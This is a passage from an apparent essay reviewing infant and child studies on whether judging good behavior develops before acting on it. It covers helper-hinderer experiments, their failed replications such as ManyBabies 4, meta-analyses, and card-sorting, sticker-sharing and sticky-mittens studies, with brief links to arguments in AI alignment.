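Five-day-olds have had almost no opportunity to learn what helping looks like, so these results are much better evidence for an unlearned ability than the 2007 study was, though it is less clear what that ability is. In the helping animation, the second ball pushes the first in the direction it already appeared to be trying to move, while in the hindering animation it reverses that movement. The non-social version removes both this difference and the apparent goal, because the first ball has no movement of its own to continue or reverse. Geraci and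 colleagues acknowledge that newborns may be responding to whether the balls' movements align, without any moral evaluation.

In the second experiment, looking times also changed between the first and second minutes, which the totals do not show. In the social version, babies looked at helping for 27.5 seconds and hindering for 12.8 seconds in the first minute, but almost equally in the second (18.1 and 17.2 seconds). In the first minute of the non-social version, they looked longer at the downward push (22.8 seconds) than at the upward push (12.9 seconds). Babies therefore responded differently to the two non-social animations, even though their total looking times did not differ significantly. The third experiment found no such change between the two minutes of the social version.

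### What a look or a reach measures

An infant who favors a helper may have noticed a difference between two events, liked one character more, or judged that helping was good. Each explanation requires stronger evidence than the one before.

Infants can notice a difference without it showing in their looking times. In Hamlin's study, the infants who watched the 2007 videos looked for about 10.8 seconds during helping events and 10.7 seconds during hindering events, yet 20 of the 24 then chose the helper.

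Infants may look longer at something because it surprises them rather than because they like it. Researchers interpreted ten-month-olds' longer looks at the climber approaching the hinderer as surprise, but three-month-olds' longer looks at the helper as a preference for it. Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom tried to justify the second interpretation with recordings of 11 of the six-month-olds from the 2007 study. All 11 had reached for the helper, and 10 had looked at it longer before reaching.

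This is weaker support than it seems. Infants may look at an object because they are about to grab it, and no recorded infant chose the hinderer, so the recordings cannot show whether infants who prefer the hinderer look at it longer. The one infant who did not look longer at the helper reached for it anyway. The newborn results are even harder to interpret as liking, because the babies were watching the events themselves. Their looking times show which scene held their attention, but not which ball they would have preferred afterwards.

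Reaching is better evidence of liking, but in these experiments each infant chose only once. If 75% of a group choose the helper, every infant may mildly prefer it, or half may strongly prefer it while the other half choose at random. One choice per infant is not enough to tell which is true.

Even infants who firmly like a character may not be judging that it did something good. People can grow fond of a restaurant because they once heard good news there. To show judgment, infants would have to respond differently to the same action when its meaning changes. Hamlin's gaze experiment provides some evidence of this, because infants preferred the character that pushed the climber uphill only when the climber seemed to want to go up. In another experiment discussed by Scarf and colleagues, eight-month-olds preferred a character that hindered an antisocial puppet to one that helped it. If they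 simply liked helpful actions, they would have preferred the helper. Scarf and colleagues argued that associations could explain this result too, for example if infants learn to match bad treatment with a bad character.

If infants judge characters by their overall behavior, one unusual act should not matter much. Woo and colleagues tested this in 11-month-olds with the ball scenario. When one puppet always helped and the other always hindered, 22 of 24 infants looked longer at the helper. The researchers then made one puppet inconsistent, for example by having it help four times and hinder once while the other hindered all five times.

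When the unusual act came last, only 27 of 48 infants looked longer at the more helpful puppet. The planned analysis of average looking times still found a preference, but two other analyses did not. When the unusual act came first, 35 of 69 did, which is what chance would produce. The preference therefore appears early but seems fragile, contrary to Millidge's claim that early judgment is also robust. The infants may have been unable to weigh conflicting evidence, or they may not have noticed or remembered the change. Their looking times showed no clear reaction to the unusual act when it came last.

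A reaching test also requires that the infant be able to reach. Hamlin excluded eight infants from the gaze and bouncing experiments because they chose neither character. The age at which a preference first appears therefore depends partly on the test. Researchers found a preference at five months by offering puppets to reach for, and at three months by measuring infants' looking. Five-day-old babies only had to watch two animations and did not need to remember who had done what.

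Researchers have not similarly reduced the demands of tasks that require infants to help. A newborn cannot push a ball up a slope, whatever it understands or prefers. The long delay between favoring helpers and helping others may therefore come partly from weak muscles and poor coordination. A fairer comparison would let infants help as easily as they can express a preference, perhaps with a screen on which looking at the climber moves it to the top.

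## Attempts to repeat the helper experiments

In the 2007 hill experiment, 26 of 28 infants chose the helper. Laboratories that later repeated it, or the 2011 box story, mostly found that between 50% and 65% of infants chose the helper, and the largest attempt found no preference. Yet on average across all studies of this kind, nearly two in three infants favor the helpful character.

### Replications by single laboratories

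Salvadori and colleagues tried the box story twice with nine-month-olds in Budapest. In the first attempt, they followed the published description as closely as they could and performed the show live. Fifteen of 24 infants chose the helper, which is consistent with chance. They then asked Hamlin for advice before a second attempt, which a new team of experimenters ran with new puppets, soft background music, animal stickers on the stage curtain and Hamlin's detailed script for offering the puppets. This time 12 of 24 infants chose the helper, while 17 of 24 chose whichever puppet was on their right.

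In *Stability of infants' preference for prosocial others*, Nighbor, Kohn and colleagues (2017) tested whether individual infants had a stable preference by offering the puppets five times to each of 20 infants aged 5 to 16 months. On the first offer, 13 chose the helper, but they did not keep choosing it over the next four, and nine infants reached almost exclusively to one side. Some may have lost interest after the first offer and reached out of habit, so the later choices do not purely measure liking. But side habits can also hide a real preference in a study that offers only one choice. If nine of 20 infants always reach to one side, and the helper is on that side half the time, about 77% of the other 11 must choose the helper for the group to reach 65%.

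Rimol, Pfuhl and colleagues (2026), in *Do 9-month-old infants prefer prosocial others?*, repeated the box story with infants from Norway and Java. According to the entry on *Young infants prefer prosocial to antisocial others* by FORRT, which catalogs replications, 58% of 24 Norwegian infants and 57% of 30 Javanese infants chose the helper. Neither figure differed significantly from chance. The entry also lists a 2018 replication by Sitch, who found no significant preference in the sample registered in advance, but did find one when the analysis included every infant who had seen the box story.

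Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020) repeated the hill experiment in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?* They used animated films that Brandon Woo and Hamlin had made. They sent Hamlin recordings of 24 pilot sessions and began the main experiment only after Hamlin confirmed that the procedure was close enough to the original. Before its reviewers saw the results, the journal agreed to publish the study. Sixteen of 32 infants chose the helper, compared with 23 of 32 who watched the same films in Woo and Hamlin's own laboratory. If the underlying rate were the same in both laboratories, a gap at least that large would still occur about one time in eight.

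| Replication | Story | Age | Chose the helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salvadori and colleagues, first attempt | Box | 9 months | 15 of 24 (63%) |
| Salvadori and colleagues, second attempt | Box | 9 months | 12 of 24 (50%) |
| Nighbor and colleagues, first choice | Box | 5–16 months | 13 of 20 (65%) |
| Rimol and colleagues, Norway | Box | 9 months | 14 of 24 (58%) |
| Rimol and colleagues, Java | Box | 9 months | 17 of 30 (57%) |
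| Schlingloff and colleagues | Hill | 14–16 months | 16 of 32 (50%) |

None of these studies found a significant preference, but that does not show that infants lack one. In the five box samples together, 71 of 122 infants (58%) chose the helper. Random choice would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in 12. The data are consistent with true rates from roughly 49% to 67%, a range that includes both no preference and a modest one but excludes the 75% that Hamlin and Wynn reported for nine-month-olds.

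Schlingloff and colleagues measured the evidence for no preference directly with a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. If infants choose at random, the probability that exactly 16 of 32 pick the helper is 14.0%. Under the rival hypothesis, every true rate of picking the helper from 0% to 100% is equally likely beforehand. Every count from 0 to 32 is then equally likely, so the probability of 16 is 1 in 33, or 3.03%. The result is therefore 4.6 times as probable under random choice as under the rival hypothesis (14.0 / 3.03). Researchers usually call this moderate evidence.

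The answer depends on which hypothesis random choice is compared with. The calculation gives the possibility that 5% of infants choose the helper as much weight as the possibility that 65% do, although nobody in this debate expects 5%. When random choice is compared with the specific claim that 64% of infants prefer the helper, the same result, 16 of 32 infants choosing the helper, favors random choice by a factor of 3.7.

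### ManyBabies 4

ManyBabies is a consortium of laboratories that run the same infant experiment and combine their data. For its fourth project, 37 laboratories repeated the hill experiment. Hamlin was the senior author of the resulting paper, *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025). The laboratories tested 1,018 infants aged 5.5 to 10.5 months and included 567 in the analysis. All used the same films. Some infants saw characters help and hinder a climber, and others saw characters push a lifeless object up and down the hill.

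In the group that saw the climber, 49.34% chose the helper. In the group that saw the lifeless object, 55.85% chose the character that pushed it up. These figures and two other percentages in the paper fit only counts of 149 of 302 infants choosing the helper and 148 of 265 choosing the upward pusher. Neither rate differs significantly from chance or from the other. If the infants' preference were based on helping, the rate should have been higher in the climber group, but it was slightly lower.

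With 302 infants, the data are consistent with a true rate of choosing the helper between about 44% and 55%. Schlingloff and colleagues' method, applied to these counts, gives a Bayes factor of about 14 in favor of random choice. The factor is around 700,000 when random choice is compared with a rate of exactly 64%, but only about 7 when it is compared with a rate of 55%. The experiment therefore nearly rules out a preference of the size reported in the earlier literature, in this version of the task, but it cannot exclude a very small one. For the lifeless object, the Bayes factor is only about 2, which is too weak to support a conclusion either way.

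What researchers assume beforehand, known as the prior, can also shift the estimate. If a researcher started out as confident in a 64% preference for the helper as if they had already seen 64 of 100 infants choose it, they would add those imaginary infants to the real ones. This would raise their estimate from the experiment's own 49% to 53% (213 of 402). The increase comes entirely from the prior, so a Bayesian estimate slightly above one half would not be new evidence that infants like helpers.

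The laboratories excluded 451 infants, or 44% of those they tested. That is a large share but an ordinary one for this task. Salvadori and colleagues also lost 44% across their two attempts, because of fussing, infants who chose neither puppet, and experimenter or equipment errors. Exclusions could have hidden a preference in ManyBabies 4 only if the excluded infants liked the helper much more than the others did. Other replications give mixed evidence on whether exclusions matter. When Schlingloff and colleagues put back five infants who had watched too little of the films, the number who chose the helper rose only from 16 of 32 to 20 of 37. In Sitch's replication, however, adding the infants outside the registered sample produced a significant preference.

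Another reason for doubt would be that many infants never took in the story. Infants who habituate have probably had enough time to absorb what they are seeing. The ManyBabies paper originally reported a main effect of habituation, with 53.29% of infants who habituated choosing the helper or upward pusher, compared with 49.21% of those who did not. Lucca, Yuen and colleagues (2025) withdrew that finding in *Correction to "Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers"*.

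The error came from coding the climber films as 1 and the lifeless-object films as 0. In such a model, the figure for habituation describes only the group coded 0, so the reported effect of 0.70 log odds applied only to infants who had seen no helping. Averaged over both groups, the effect was 0.20, with a 95% interval from −0.25 to 0.63 and a Bayes factor of 1.73 in favor of no effect, which is close to no evidence. An average of 0.20 and an effect of 0.70 in the lifeless-object group imply an effect of about −0.3 among infants who saw the climber. Those who habituated to the helping films were, if anything, a little less likely to choose the helper. Incomplete habituation is therefore a poor explanation for the missing preference, and the correction did not change the study's conclusions.

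### Why the average is still 64%

The meta-analysis *Infants' Evaluation of Prosocial and Antisocial Agents* (Margoni and Surian, 2018) combined 61 results from 26 published and unpublished studies, covering 1,244 children between 4 and 32 months old. Besides helping and hindering, the studies covered fair and unfair sharing, giving and taking objects, and comforting and harming others. On average, 68% of children chose the kinder character, and the rate did not change with age.

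*Infants' Social Evaluations Revisited* (Margoni and Tan, 2026) updated this work with 181 results from 4,036 infants, and included studies that measured looking as well as reaching. The average preference was 64%, with a 95% interval from 61% to 68%. It varied little with age, type of measure or story, but it differed between live shows and films, and was weaker in studies with larger samples.

The average can stay at 64% even though the largest experiment found 49%, partly because Margoni and Surian used a random-effects model. This kind of model assumes that the true rate differs from one study to the next, so even a very large study is informative mainly about its own version of the task. With the amount of variation they estimated, a study of 302 infants would count only about twice as much as a study of 16. This is reasonable if the studies measure different things, but the resulting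 average is not a prediction for any particular experiment.

A 64% rate would also be a weak preference. In the earlier signal-detection model of a child choosing between two words, it corresponds to a d′ of about 0.5, half the value for the child who "knows the word only weakly".

Small studies rarely detect a preference this weak. With 16 infants, at least 13 have to choose the helper for the result to be significant by the usual two-tailed test. If the true rate is 64%, the probability that exactly k infants do so is

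P(k) = [16! / (k! (16 − k)!)] × 0.64ᵏ × 0.36¹⁶⁻ᵏ

This gives 7.9% for 13 infants, 3.0% for 14, 0.7% for 15 and 0.1% for all 16. These add up to about a 12% chance that such a study succeeds. Repeating the calculation for other sample sizes shows how many infants a convincing test needs.

| Infants in the study | Helper choices needed | Chance of success if the true rate is 64% |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 13 | 12% |
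| 24 | 18 | 18% |
| 32 | 23 | 23% |
| 100 | 61 | 77% |
| 302 | 169 | Over 99% |

Most of the single-laboratory replications were therefore likely to fail even if infants had the average preference. The original findings would also have been unlikely. At a true rate of 64%, 26 or more of 28 infants would choose the helper in about one in 2,000 experiments. Salvadori and colleagues cite a summary by Hamlin of results from the hill, ball and box stories, in which 179 of 215 infants, or 83%, chose the helper. With that many infants, chance alone does not explain the difference between 64% and 83%. Either the early experiments elicited a much stronger preference than the later ones, or the collected results left out less favorable ones.

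### Competing explanations

Selective publication would produce results like these. If the true rate of choosing the helper were 64% and journals printed only the 16-infant studies in which at least 13 infants chose the helper, the printed studies would average 84%. Margoni and Surian found signs of such selection. The rate was 70% in published studies and 64% in unpublished ones, and the spread of results among experiments with exactly 16 infants suggested that some with weaker results had not been published. Three unpublished studies found no preference, two of them by Hamlin or by Woo and Hamlin.

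Margoni and Tan analyzed three times as many results and detected no publication bias. But they also found that larger studies show weaker preferences. Selective publication would produce this pattern, because a small study needs a lopsided result to reach significance. The pattern could also arise because one laboratory testing 16 infants may run each session more carefully than 37 laboratories can. Selective publication probably inflated the early numbers, but it does not explain why the ManyBabies 4 result was lower than even the 64% in unpublished studies.

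Half of the results in the 2018 meta-analysis came from Hamlin and collaborators, and Schlingloff and colleagues note that these showed larger effects than those from independent laboratories. A skilled team may know ways to keep infants calm and attentive that a methods section does not record. But a lack of expertise alone cannot explain the failed replications. The second Budapest attempt and the study of 15-month-olds failed despite Hamlin's advice, and Hamlin helped lead ManyBabies 4. In *Moral kombat (with Kiley Hamlin)* (2026), an episode of the podcast It's Innate, Hamlin also discussed recently struggling to replicate classic findings in the laboratory, though not online.

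The use of film may explain the ManyBabies 4 result. Showing the same recording everywhere keeps the events identical, but it could also change how babies engage with the characters, according to PsyPost's *Are babies moral blank slates?* (2025). The difference between live shows and films in the updated meta-analysis gives this some support. But the box replications by Salvadori's and Nighbor's groups were live and found little preference for the helper, whereas 20 of 24 infants in Hamlin's 2015 experiment chose the helper after watching videos of the original hill show. Film may weaken the preference, but the format alone does not determine whether infants show it.

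The choice of story may matter more. Most failed replications used the hill or the box, and Margoni and Surian found stronger preferences when characters gave or took objects, as in the ball story. Woo and colleagues chose the ball story for this reason, and 22 of their 24 eleven-month-olds looked longer at the helper. Schlingloff and colleagues list two more studies that used the ball. One found a preference in children aged one to three, and the other found a weaker preference at 15 to 18 months and none in younger infants. In the larger set of studies, however, Margoni and Tan no longer found much difference between types of story. No group has yet run a replication of the ball story as large as the ManyBabies study of the hill, so the ball's better record rests on far fewer infants.

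Woo and colleagues also measured looking instead of reaching, and found that infants looked at the helper for an average of 10.1 seconds and at the hinderer for 6.6. A reach is a single choice between two objects, often made in front of a stranger, so shyness or a habit of reaching to one side can determine it. Looking time accumulates over half a minute, and families can take part from home by video call. Woo and colleagues suggest that infants in ManyBabies 4 may have been especially wary of strangers because the laboratories tested them soon after the COVID-19 lockdowns. That would fit Hamlin's better results online, but it cannot explain the failures in Budapest, which date from 2015 and 2018. And if looking were generally the more sensitive measure, studies that used it should show a clearly higher rate, but Margoni and Tan did not find one.

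Infants may have no preference for helpers at all. ManyBabies 4 is by far the best evidence for this, because the study was large, the laboratories fixed their plan in advance, and the paper would have been published whatever the result. PsyPost quotes Michael Frank, who founded the consortium, as warning against concluding too quickly that the original finding was wrong. The ball experiment supports that caution. If infants were equally drawn to both puppets, a split as uneven as 22 to 2 would occur about once in 28,000 attempts, and Woo and colleagues had registered their method and main analysis beforehand. Something about the helper held those infants' attention, though not necessarily its helpfulness.

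The evidence best fits a preference that is modest on average, present in some versions of the task and very small or absent in others. For the hill films and the reaching test, the best estimate of the preference in the first year of life is now close to zero. This weakens one of the main pieces of evidence that judging develops early. The looking studies, including the one with newborns, still suggest that it does, but looking longer at a character is the response that least resembles a judgment.

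### Small changes in behavior

Robustness, as Millidge uses the term, concerns new situations. Infants who have seen only puppets that always help or always hinder have been tested on just the simplest case, and real people are less consistent. When Woo and colleagues had one puppet break its pattern once in five acts, infants no longer reliably looked longer at the more helpful puppet (counts given earlier).

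The design should have made this easy. Each puppet performed all five of its acts before the other began, to reduce the load on memory. In every version, the second puppet was consistent, always returning the ball or always taking it. An infant could therefore have given the right answer without weighing good acts against bad ones, by ignoring the inconsistent puppet and looking toward a puppet that always helped or away from one that always hindered.

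When the odd act came last, infants looked at the more helpful puppet for 12.0 seconds on average and at the other for 9.6. This difference was significant in the planned analysis, but that analysis had not allowed for the fact that time spent looking at one puppet is time not spent looking at the other. When the researchers instead calculated each infant's share of looking, the helpful puppet's share was 54%, which was not significantly above half. When the odd act came first, the helpful puppet's share was 52%. Woo and colleagues suggest that infants may give more weight to first impressions, as adults do, or may need to see several consistent acts before they can form an impression.

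Infants had also done poorly on reaching tests in earlier experiments. In one by Steckler, Woo and Hamlin, nine-month-olds showed no preference between a consistent and an inconsistent puppet. In another by Shimizu and colleagues, infants of 15 to 18 months reached for the more helpful puppet, but those of 6, 9 and 12 months did not. These studies mainly used the box story, so the younger infants may have failed because the story was hard to follow. That explanation is much less likely for the ball experiment, because a separate group of infants of the same age had succeeded with the same puppets and acts.

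Infants seem to have more difficulty with inconsistent behavior than with other complications. Woo and colleagues review experiments in which infants and toddlers took account of what a character intended or knew, or of how the recipient of its actions had behaved before. Some required keeping track of several puppets at once, but none included a puppet that acted both well and badly. If those results hold up, infants' judgments can be sophisticated in one respect and still fail after a small change in another. However, many of the results come from the same reaching task and similarly small samples, so they have the same weaknesses as the simpler findings.

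The difficulty also lasts well beyond infancy. Woo and colleagues describe a study in which Yucel and colleagues tested children aged four, six and eight. All three age groups preferred a character who was always kind over one who was always unkind, but only the older children reliably distinguished these characters from one who was sometimes kind and sometimes unkind. Four-year-olds can already pick up a dropped ball and hand it back, so children learn to help in this way before they can reliably judge someone who does so only some of the time.

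## Gaps between knowing and doing in early childhood

Studies of infants' preferences can suggest when judging begins, but not when doing begins. Psychologists have tested more fairly which comes first by having young children judge and act on the same material, such as picture cards, stickers, hidden balls and toys covered in Velcro. A further complication in these tests is that a child who can act well may not want to.

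### Sorting cards

In *An age-related dissociation between knowing rules and using them*, Zelazo, Frye and Rapus (1996) gave preschoolers a sorting game that is now a standard test. In a typical version, one tray has a picture of a blue rabbit and the other a red boat, and the child sorts cards showing red rabbits and blue boats. In the color game, a red rabbit goes with the red boat. After a few cards, the experimenter announces the shape game, in which a red rabbit goes with the blue rabbit. Most three-year-olds can point to the right tray when asked where rabbits go in the shape game, but they then put the next red rabbit with the red boat, still sorting by color.

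Most children grow out of this by about five. In *Development of reference assignment in children*, which used the same task, 5 of 20 three-year-olds and 16 of 24 five-year-olds switched to the second rule, though all of them had sorted perfectly by the first. Children can also keep using the first rule for a surprisingly long time. In *Stuck in the moment*, Garcia and Dick (2013) waited a week or a month before giving preschoolers the second rule again, and 70% still sorted by the first, even after a month.

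Children's sorting errors look like a real inability to act on something they know, since children gain nothing by sticking to the old rule, but the question about rabbits is also easier than the sorting. The question mentions only shape, while the card in the child's hand matches one tray by shape and the other by color. In *All together now* (2001), Munakata and Yerys added the same conflict to the question by asking, in effect, where the *red rabbits* go in the shape game. The gap between knowing and doing then disappeared, because three-year-olds did about as badly on the question as on the sorting.

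*Rule selection versus rule execution in preschoolers* (Jacques, Zelazo and colleagues, 1999) came even closer to testing evaluative competence. Three-year-olds watched a puppet sort the cards and judged whether it was right. They tended to approve when the puppet kept using the old rule, the same mistake they made themselves. Three-year-olds can therefore state the rule before they can follow it, but they are no better at judging whether someone else has followed it than at following it themselves. Judging the puppet is much closer to what Millidge had in mind than stating the rule is.

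The age at which children can follow a rule also depends on how the cards look. *Children Only 3 Years Old Can Succeed at Conditional "If, Then" Reasoning* used a different game, in which a color tells the child which of two shapes is correct. Three-year-olds fail when the color is in the background but succeed when the shapes themselves are colored, 12 to 18 months earlier than previous studies had reported. In card sorting, by contrast, young children switch rules more easily when the color and the shape are not parts of one object.

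### Sharing stickers

*I Should but I Won't* (Smith, Blake and Harris, 2013) studied fairness in 102 children aged three to eight at the Boston Museum of Science. Each child received four scratch-and-sniff stickers. Some children could give any number to a child they didn't know who would visit later, and others said how many they *should* give. In a second study, 59 new children said how many they *would* give.

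| Age | Should give | Would give | Actually gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–4 | 1.76 | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| 5–6 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 1.15 |
| 7–8 | 2.00 | 2.09 | 1.71 |

At every age, children thought they should give about half. Those under seven gave much less, while the amount seven- and eight-year-olds gave did not differ significantly from half.

Each column comes from different children, so the averages do not show that any child broke a rule they had endorsed. But the researchers also asked the children who had shared how many stickers another child should have given them. Among three- and four-year-olds, 70% had given less than they said the other child should have given them, compared with 58% of five- and six-year-olds and 24% of the oldest group. Children give up nothing by saying that someone else should be generous, which may exaggerate this gap. The youngest group also had only 11 children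 with a real chance to share.

An inability to share fairly cannot explain the result, because the children only had to put stickers in an envelope, and four stickers are easy to halve. Smith and colleagues also describe a study across several cultures in which children as young as three usually split things equally between two dolls, but kept more for themselves when they were one of the recipients.

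The children might still have wanted to share but been unable to resist keeping the stickers. To test this, the researchers measured self-control with a game in which children say "night" when they see a sun and "day" when they see a moon. Children who were better at it shared a little more, but the link disappeared once the researchers controlled for age. The game may not measure the kind of self-control that sharing requires, because a child could keep all the stickers by doing nothing. The children's predictions in the second study are stronger evidence against a failure of self-control. Children under seven expected to give less than half, so most were not failing to carry out a generous plan. The youngest did predict giving nearly twice what others their age gave. That difference was not significant, but with groups of 18 and 11, this does not rule out some wishful thinking.

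Smith and colleagues concluded that children give the norm more weight as they get older. Among children whose reasons could be classified, 20% of the youngest and 81% of the oldest mentioned fairness or kindness when explaining how much they had given. But the children explained their choices after making them, and their reasons matched the amounts so closely that they may simply have been describing what they chose.

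*The developmental origins of fairness*, a review by Blake, McAuliffe and Warneken (2014), describes a general "knowledge-behavior gap" between what children know about fairness and how they act. In earlier experiments by Blake and McAuliffe, children aged four to seven refused unfair offers that gave them less than another child, but accepted unfair offers that gave them more. Only eight-year-olds refused both.

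The fairness gap therefore gives little evidence about whether children learn to judge before they learn to produce, because the younger children could already do both. But it is relevant to how alignment researchers use the idea. *Sharp left turn discourse*, an essay on whether alignment generalizes further than capabilities, describes the optimistic argument as starting from an AI that is "robustly motivated" to be obedient or helpful. Four-year-olds who can say what is fair, and divide things fairly between dolls, still keep the stickers for themselves, so a learner's ability to recognize good behavior is not evidence that it has this motivation.

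### Looking for a hidden ball

Infants sometimes appear to know things that toddlers cannot use. In *Origins of knowledge* (1992), Spelke and colleagues showed infants as young as two and a half months a ball rolling behind a screen. When the researchers raised the screen, the infants looked longer if the ball was on the far side of a barrier that should have stopped it.

Berthier, DeBlois and colleagues (2000), in *Where's the ball?*, gave young children a search task. A ball rolls down a ramp behind a screen with four doors. A wall on the ramp stops it, and the top of the wall sticks up above the screen, so a child who understands that the wall blocks the ball can tell which door to open. Two-year-olds did little better than guessing, as did most children of two and a half. Three-year-olds usually found the ball.

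*Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour* (Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues, 2024) combined 76 studies of how 1,899 infants aged 3 to 12 months respond to physical events and to people's actions. It found that visual novelty and conceptual novelty each had an independent effect on looking. Infants' longer looks across this literature are therefore not just a response to new sights, but infants in any single experiment may still have looked longer because something was visually different, without any expectation about walls.

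The number of doors does not explain the toddlers' failure either. In the signal-detection model described earlier, a child with weak knowledge (a d′ of 1) would choose correctly among four options about 55% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing. If two-year-olds had even weak knowledge they could use to search, they should have done clearly better than they did.

*Representation of objects and events* (Keen, 2003) offers a better explanation. An infant in the looking task sees the outcome and only has to find it odd. A toddler in the search task has to predict where the ball will be, using the visible part of the wall as a clue, and then choose a door. When Keen and colleagues later showed two-year-olds the outcome instead of asking them to search, the children tended to look longer at impossible results, much as infants do.

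This is probably the clearest case in early childhood of recognizing a wrong result before being able to produce a right one. But it concerns what is physically possible, not what is good. It also doesn't show that infants already have the knowledge toddlers lack, because a sense that something is wrong might be of no use for planning if it is triggered only when the result appears.

### When infants start to help

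In *Altruistic helping in human infants and young chimpanzees* (2006), Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello tested whether 24 infants aged 18 months would help an adult with ten different problems. For example, the adult dropped a marker and couldn't reach it, or walked into a closed cabinet with both arms full of magazines. Of the 24 infants, 22 helped with at least one problem, usually within ten seconds and before the adult looked at them for help. In six of the ten situations, infants helped significantly more often when the adult had a real problem than in a control version, such as one where the adult threw the marker down on purpose.

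Warneken and Tomasello then tested younger infants in *Helping and cooperation at 14 months of age* (2007). The 14-month-olds handed over objects that an adult could not reach but did not reliably help with more complicated problems.

Taken at face value, the helper-hinderer experiments show that infants prefer helpers at three to six months, 8 to 11 months before the earliest such helping. Motor development could account for much of that gap. *The sticky mittens paradigm* (van den Berg and Gredebäck, 2020) reports that infants first reach clearly for objects between four and six months, and learn to open their hands to fit the object only at seven or eight months.

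The early date for infants' preference for a helper is also in doubt. The ManyBabies laboratories found no such preference in the first year, and Schlingloff and colleagues found none at around 15 months, an age at which infants in other studies were already handing dropped objects back to adults. Concluding from these studies alone that helping comes first would be as shaky as the usual conclusion that judgment does, because infants may fail to choose the helper for reasons unrelated to judgment, and the choice and helping tasks have little in common. Until researchers agree on when the preference appears, the time between it and helping cannot be evidence for either order.

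It is also unclear whether infants recognize helping. *Young Children's Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent's Utility* compared a character who made it easier for another to reach a goal with one who made similar movements that did not help, or helped less than they could have. Infants did not tell the two apart, and the results gave some positive evidence that they saw no difference. They did understand the goal, so the animations were not simply too confusing.

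Almost by definition, a child understands a person's goal no later than she helps them reach it. *Pro-social cognition*, a philosophical paper on early helping, argues that seeing a hand under a table as an attempt to pick up a pen means understanding the movement in terms of its goal, not just predicting where the hand will end up. An infant who returns dropped markers but leaves thrown ones must have some grasp of what the adult wants. Researchers can test whether understanding or action comes first only where a child could do the right thing without understanding it.

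### Sticky mittens

Infants may also learn to understand actions by performing them. Three-month-olds cannot yet pick things up, but with Velcro mittens they can pick up Velcro-covered toys by swiping at them. *Action experience alters 3-month-old infants’ perception of others’ actions* (Sommerville, Woodward and Needham, 2005) used these mittens with 30 infants. Half played with a ball and a bear for 200 seconds and then watched an actor reach for one of two similar toys. The other half watched first and played afterwards.

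Once the infants had grown bored with the reach, the researchers swapped the toys' positions. The actor then reached either to the old place, which held a different toy, or to the new place for the same toy. Infants who think of a reach as aimed at a toy should be more surprised when the actor reaches for a different one. Of the 15 infants who had played first, 11 looked longer at the reach for the different toy, compared with 4 of the 15 who had only watched. Among those who had played first, the effect was larger in infants who spent more time touching toys while looking at them. Watching first had no clear effect on how infants played.

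Skerry, Carey and Spelke (2013), in *First-person action experience reveals sensitivity to action efficiency in prereaching infants*, tested what infants learn from using sticky mittens. Infants watched an actor reach over a barrier for an object until they lost interest, and the researchers then removed the barrier. The familiar arched reach was now needlessly long, and a new, straight reach was efficient. Twenty infants who had used the sticky mittens looked longer at the arched reach. Twenty who had worn mittens without Velcro did not, and neither did 20 with no training. The training had involved no barriers, so the infants had not practiced reaching around them. Skerry and colleagues suggested that infants already expect people to act efficiently, and that the mittens only helped them recognize the actor's goal.

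If so, infants without training should succeed when the goal is obvious. Liu, Brooks and Spelke (2019), in *Origins of the concepts cause, cost, and goal in prereaching infants*, tested this with 152 untrained infants aged about three and a half months. In the most important videos, a ball lit up when an actor touched it. In others, the actor's hand stopped two centimeters short of the ball, which lit up half a second later. In every condition except the control, the actor had first reached over a barrier that was in the way.

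| What the actor did | Infants | Looking at arched reach | Looking at direct reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked up the ball with a gloved hand | 20 | 18.0 s | 16.8 s |
| Picked up the ball with a bare hand | 20 | 9.7 s | 8.0 s |
| Lit the ball by touching it | 20 | 15.4 s | 12.4 s |
| Same, replication | 26 | 12.2 s | 7.8 s |
| Stopped short before the ball lit up | 20 | 15.3 s | 16.4 s |
| Same, replication | 26 | 11.4 s | 12.9 s |
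| Lit the ball by touching it, barrier never in the way (control) | 20 | 8.8 s | 10.1 s |

Infants looked significantly longer at the arched reach than at the direct one when a bare hand picked up the ball, and also in both experiments where touching the ball made it light up. In the control, they looked slightly longer at the direct reach, so a general preference for curved movements does not explain these results. The researchers preregistered the replication, and the experimenters did not know which videos each infant was watching.

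Three-month-olds can respond differently to more and less efficient ways of reaching before they can reach for things themselves. Something like judging therefore seems to come before doing for the same kind of action. However, Liu and colleagues point out that infants may not expect efficiency, and might instead be reacting to the disappearance of the barrier from a path they had learned.

Woo, Liu and Spelke (2023), in *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches*, found a similar explanation for the original mittens result. When an actor always reaches for the same toy in the same place, the goal could be the toy or the place. Twenty untrained three-month-olds who saw this looked equally long at a reach for a new toy and a reach to a new place, 22.0 seconds each. Infants learned that the toy was the goal when the actor reached for it in different places, and that the place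 was the goal when the actor kept reaching there whatever it held. They drew no such conclusions from passive movements. Untrained infants in the earlier studies may have understood that the reach had a goal without any reason to assume it was the toy.

Liu and Almeida (2023), in *Knowing before doing*, reanalyzed the original data from 650 infants in eight articles. The results depended most on whether the action had a visible effect on contact and whether it gave clear evidence of the actor's goal. They concluded that these features drive infants' understanding, rather than the experience of moving.

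The mittens may not teach infants to do anything, which is another reason to doubt that they show doing coming first. Objects stick to the Velcro, so infants can succeed without learning to grasp. Van den Berg and Gredebäck reviewed 17 studies and found consistent effects on how infants see other people's actions but only weak support for effects on infants' own reaching. Some of the apparent gains in reaching came from a group that already reached more than the others before training. *A Pre‐registered sticky mittens study* (van den Berg, Libertus and colleagues, 2022) then tested 96 Swedish three-month-olds and found that two weeks of daily practice did not improve successful reaching.

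Acting still seems to improve infants' understanding. In experiments by Gerson and Woodward, infants who wore the mittens learned something that infants who only watched an adult use them did not, though the benefit was limited to toys the infants had handled. When Liu and colleagues pooled their data with those of Skerry's group, they also found more robust effects after training. Ni Choisdealbha and Meltzoff (2025), in *Advances in understanding the perception-production link*, conclude that acting influences how infants perceive actions, but not necessarily by giving them a motor program to replay while they watch. *Exploring infant action processing* suggests that infants may benefit from the information they gain by acting, for instance about causes. The evidence best fits the view that infants have some understanding before they begin to reach, and that experience then sharpens it.

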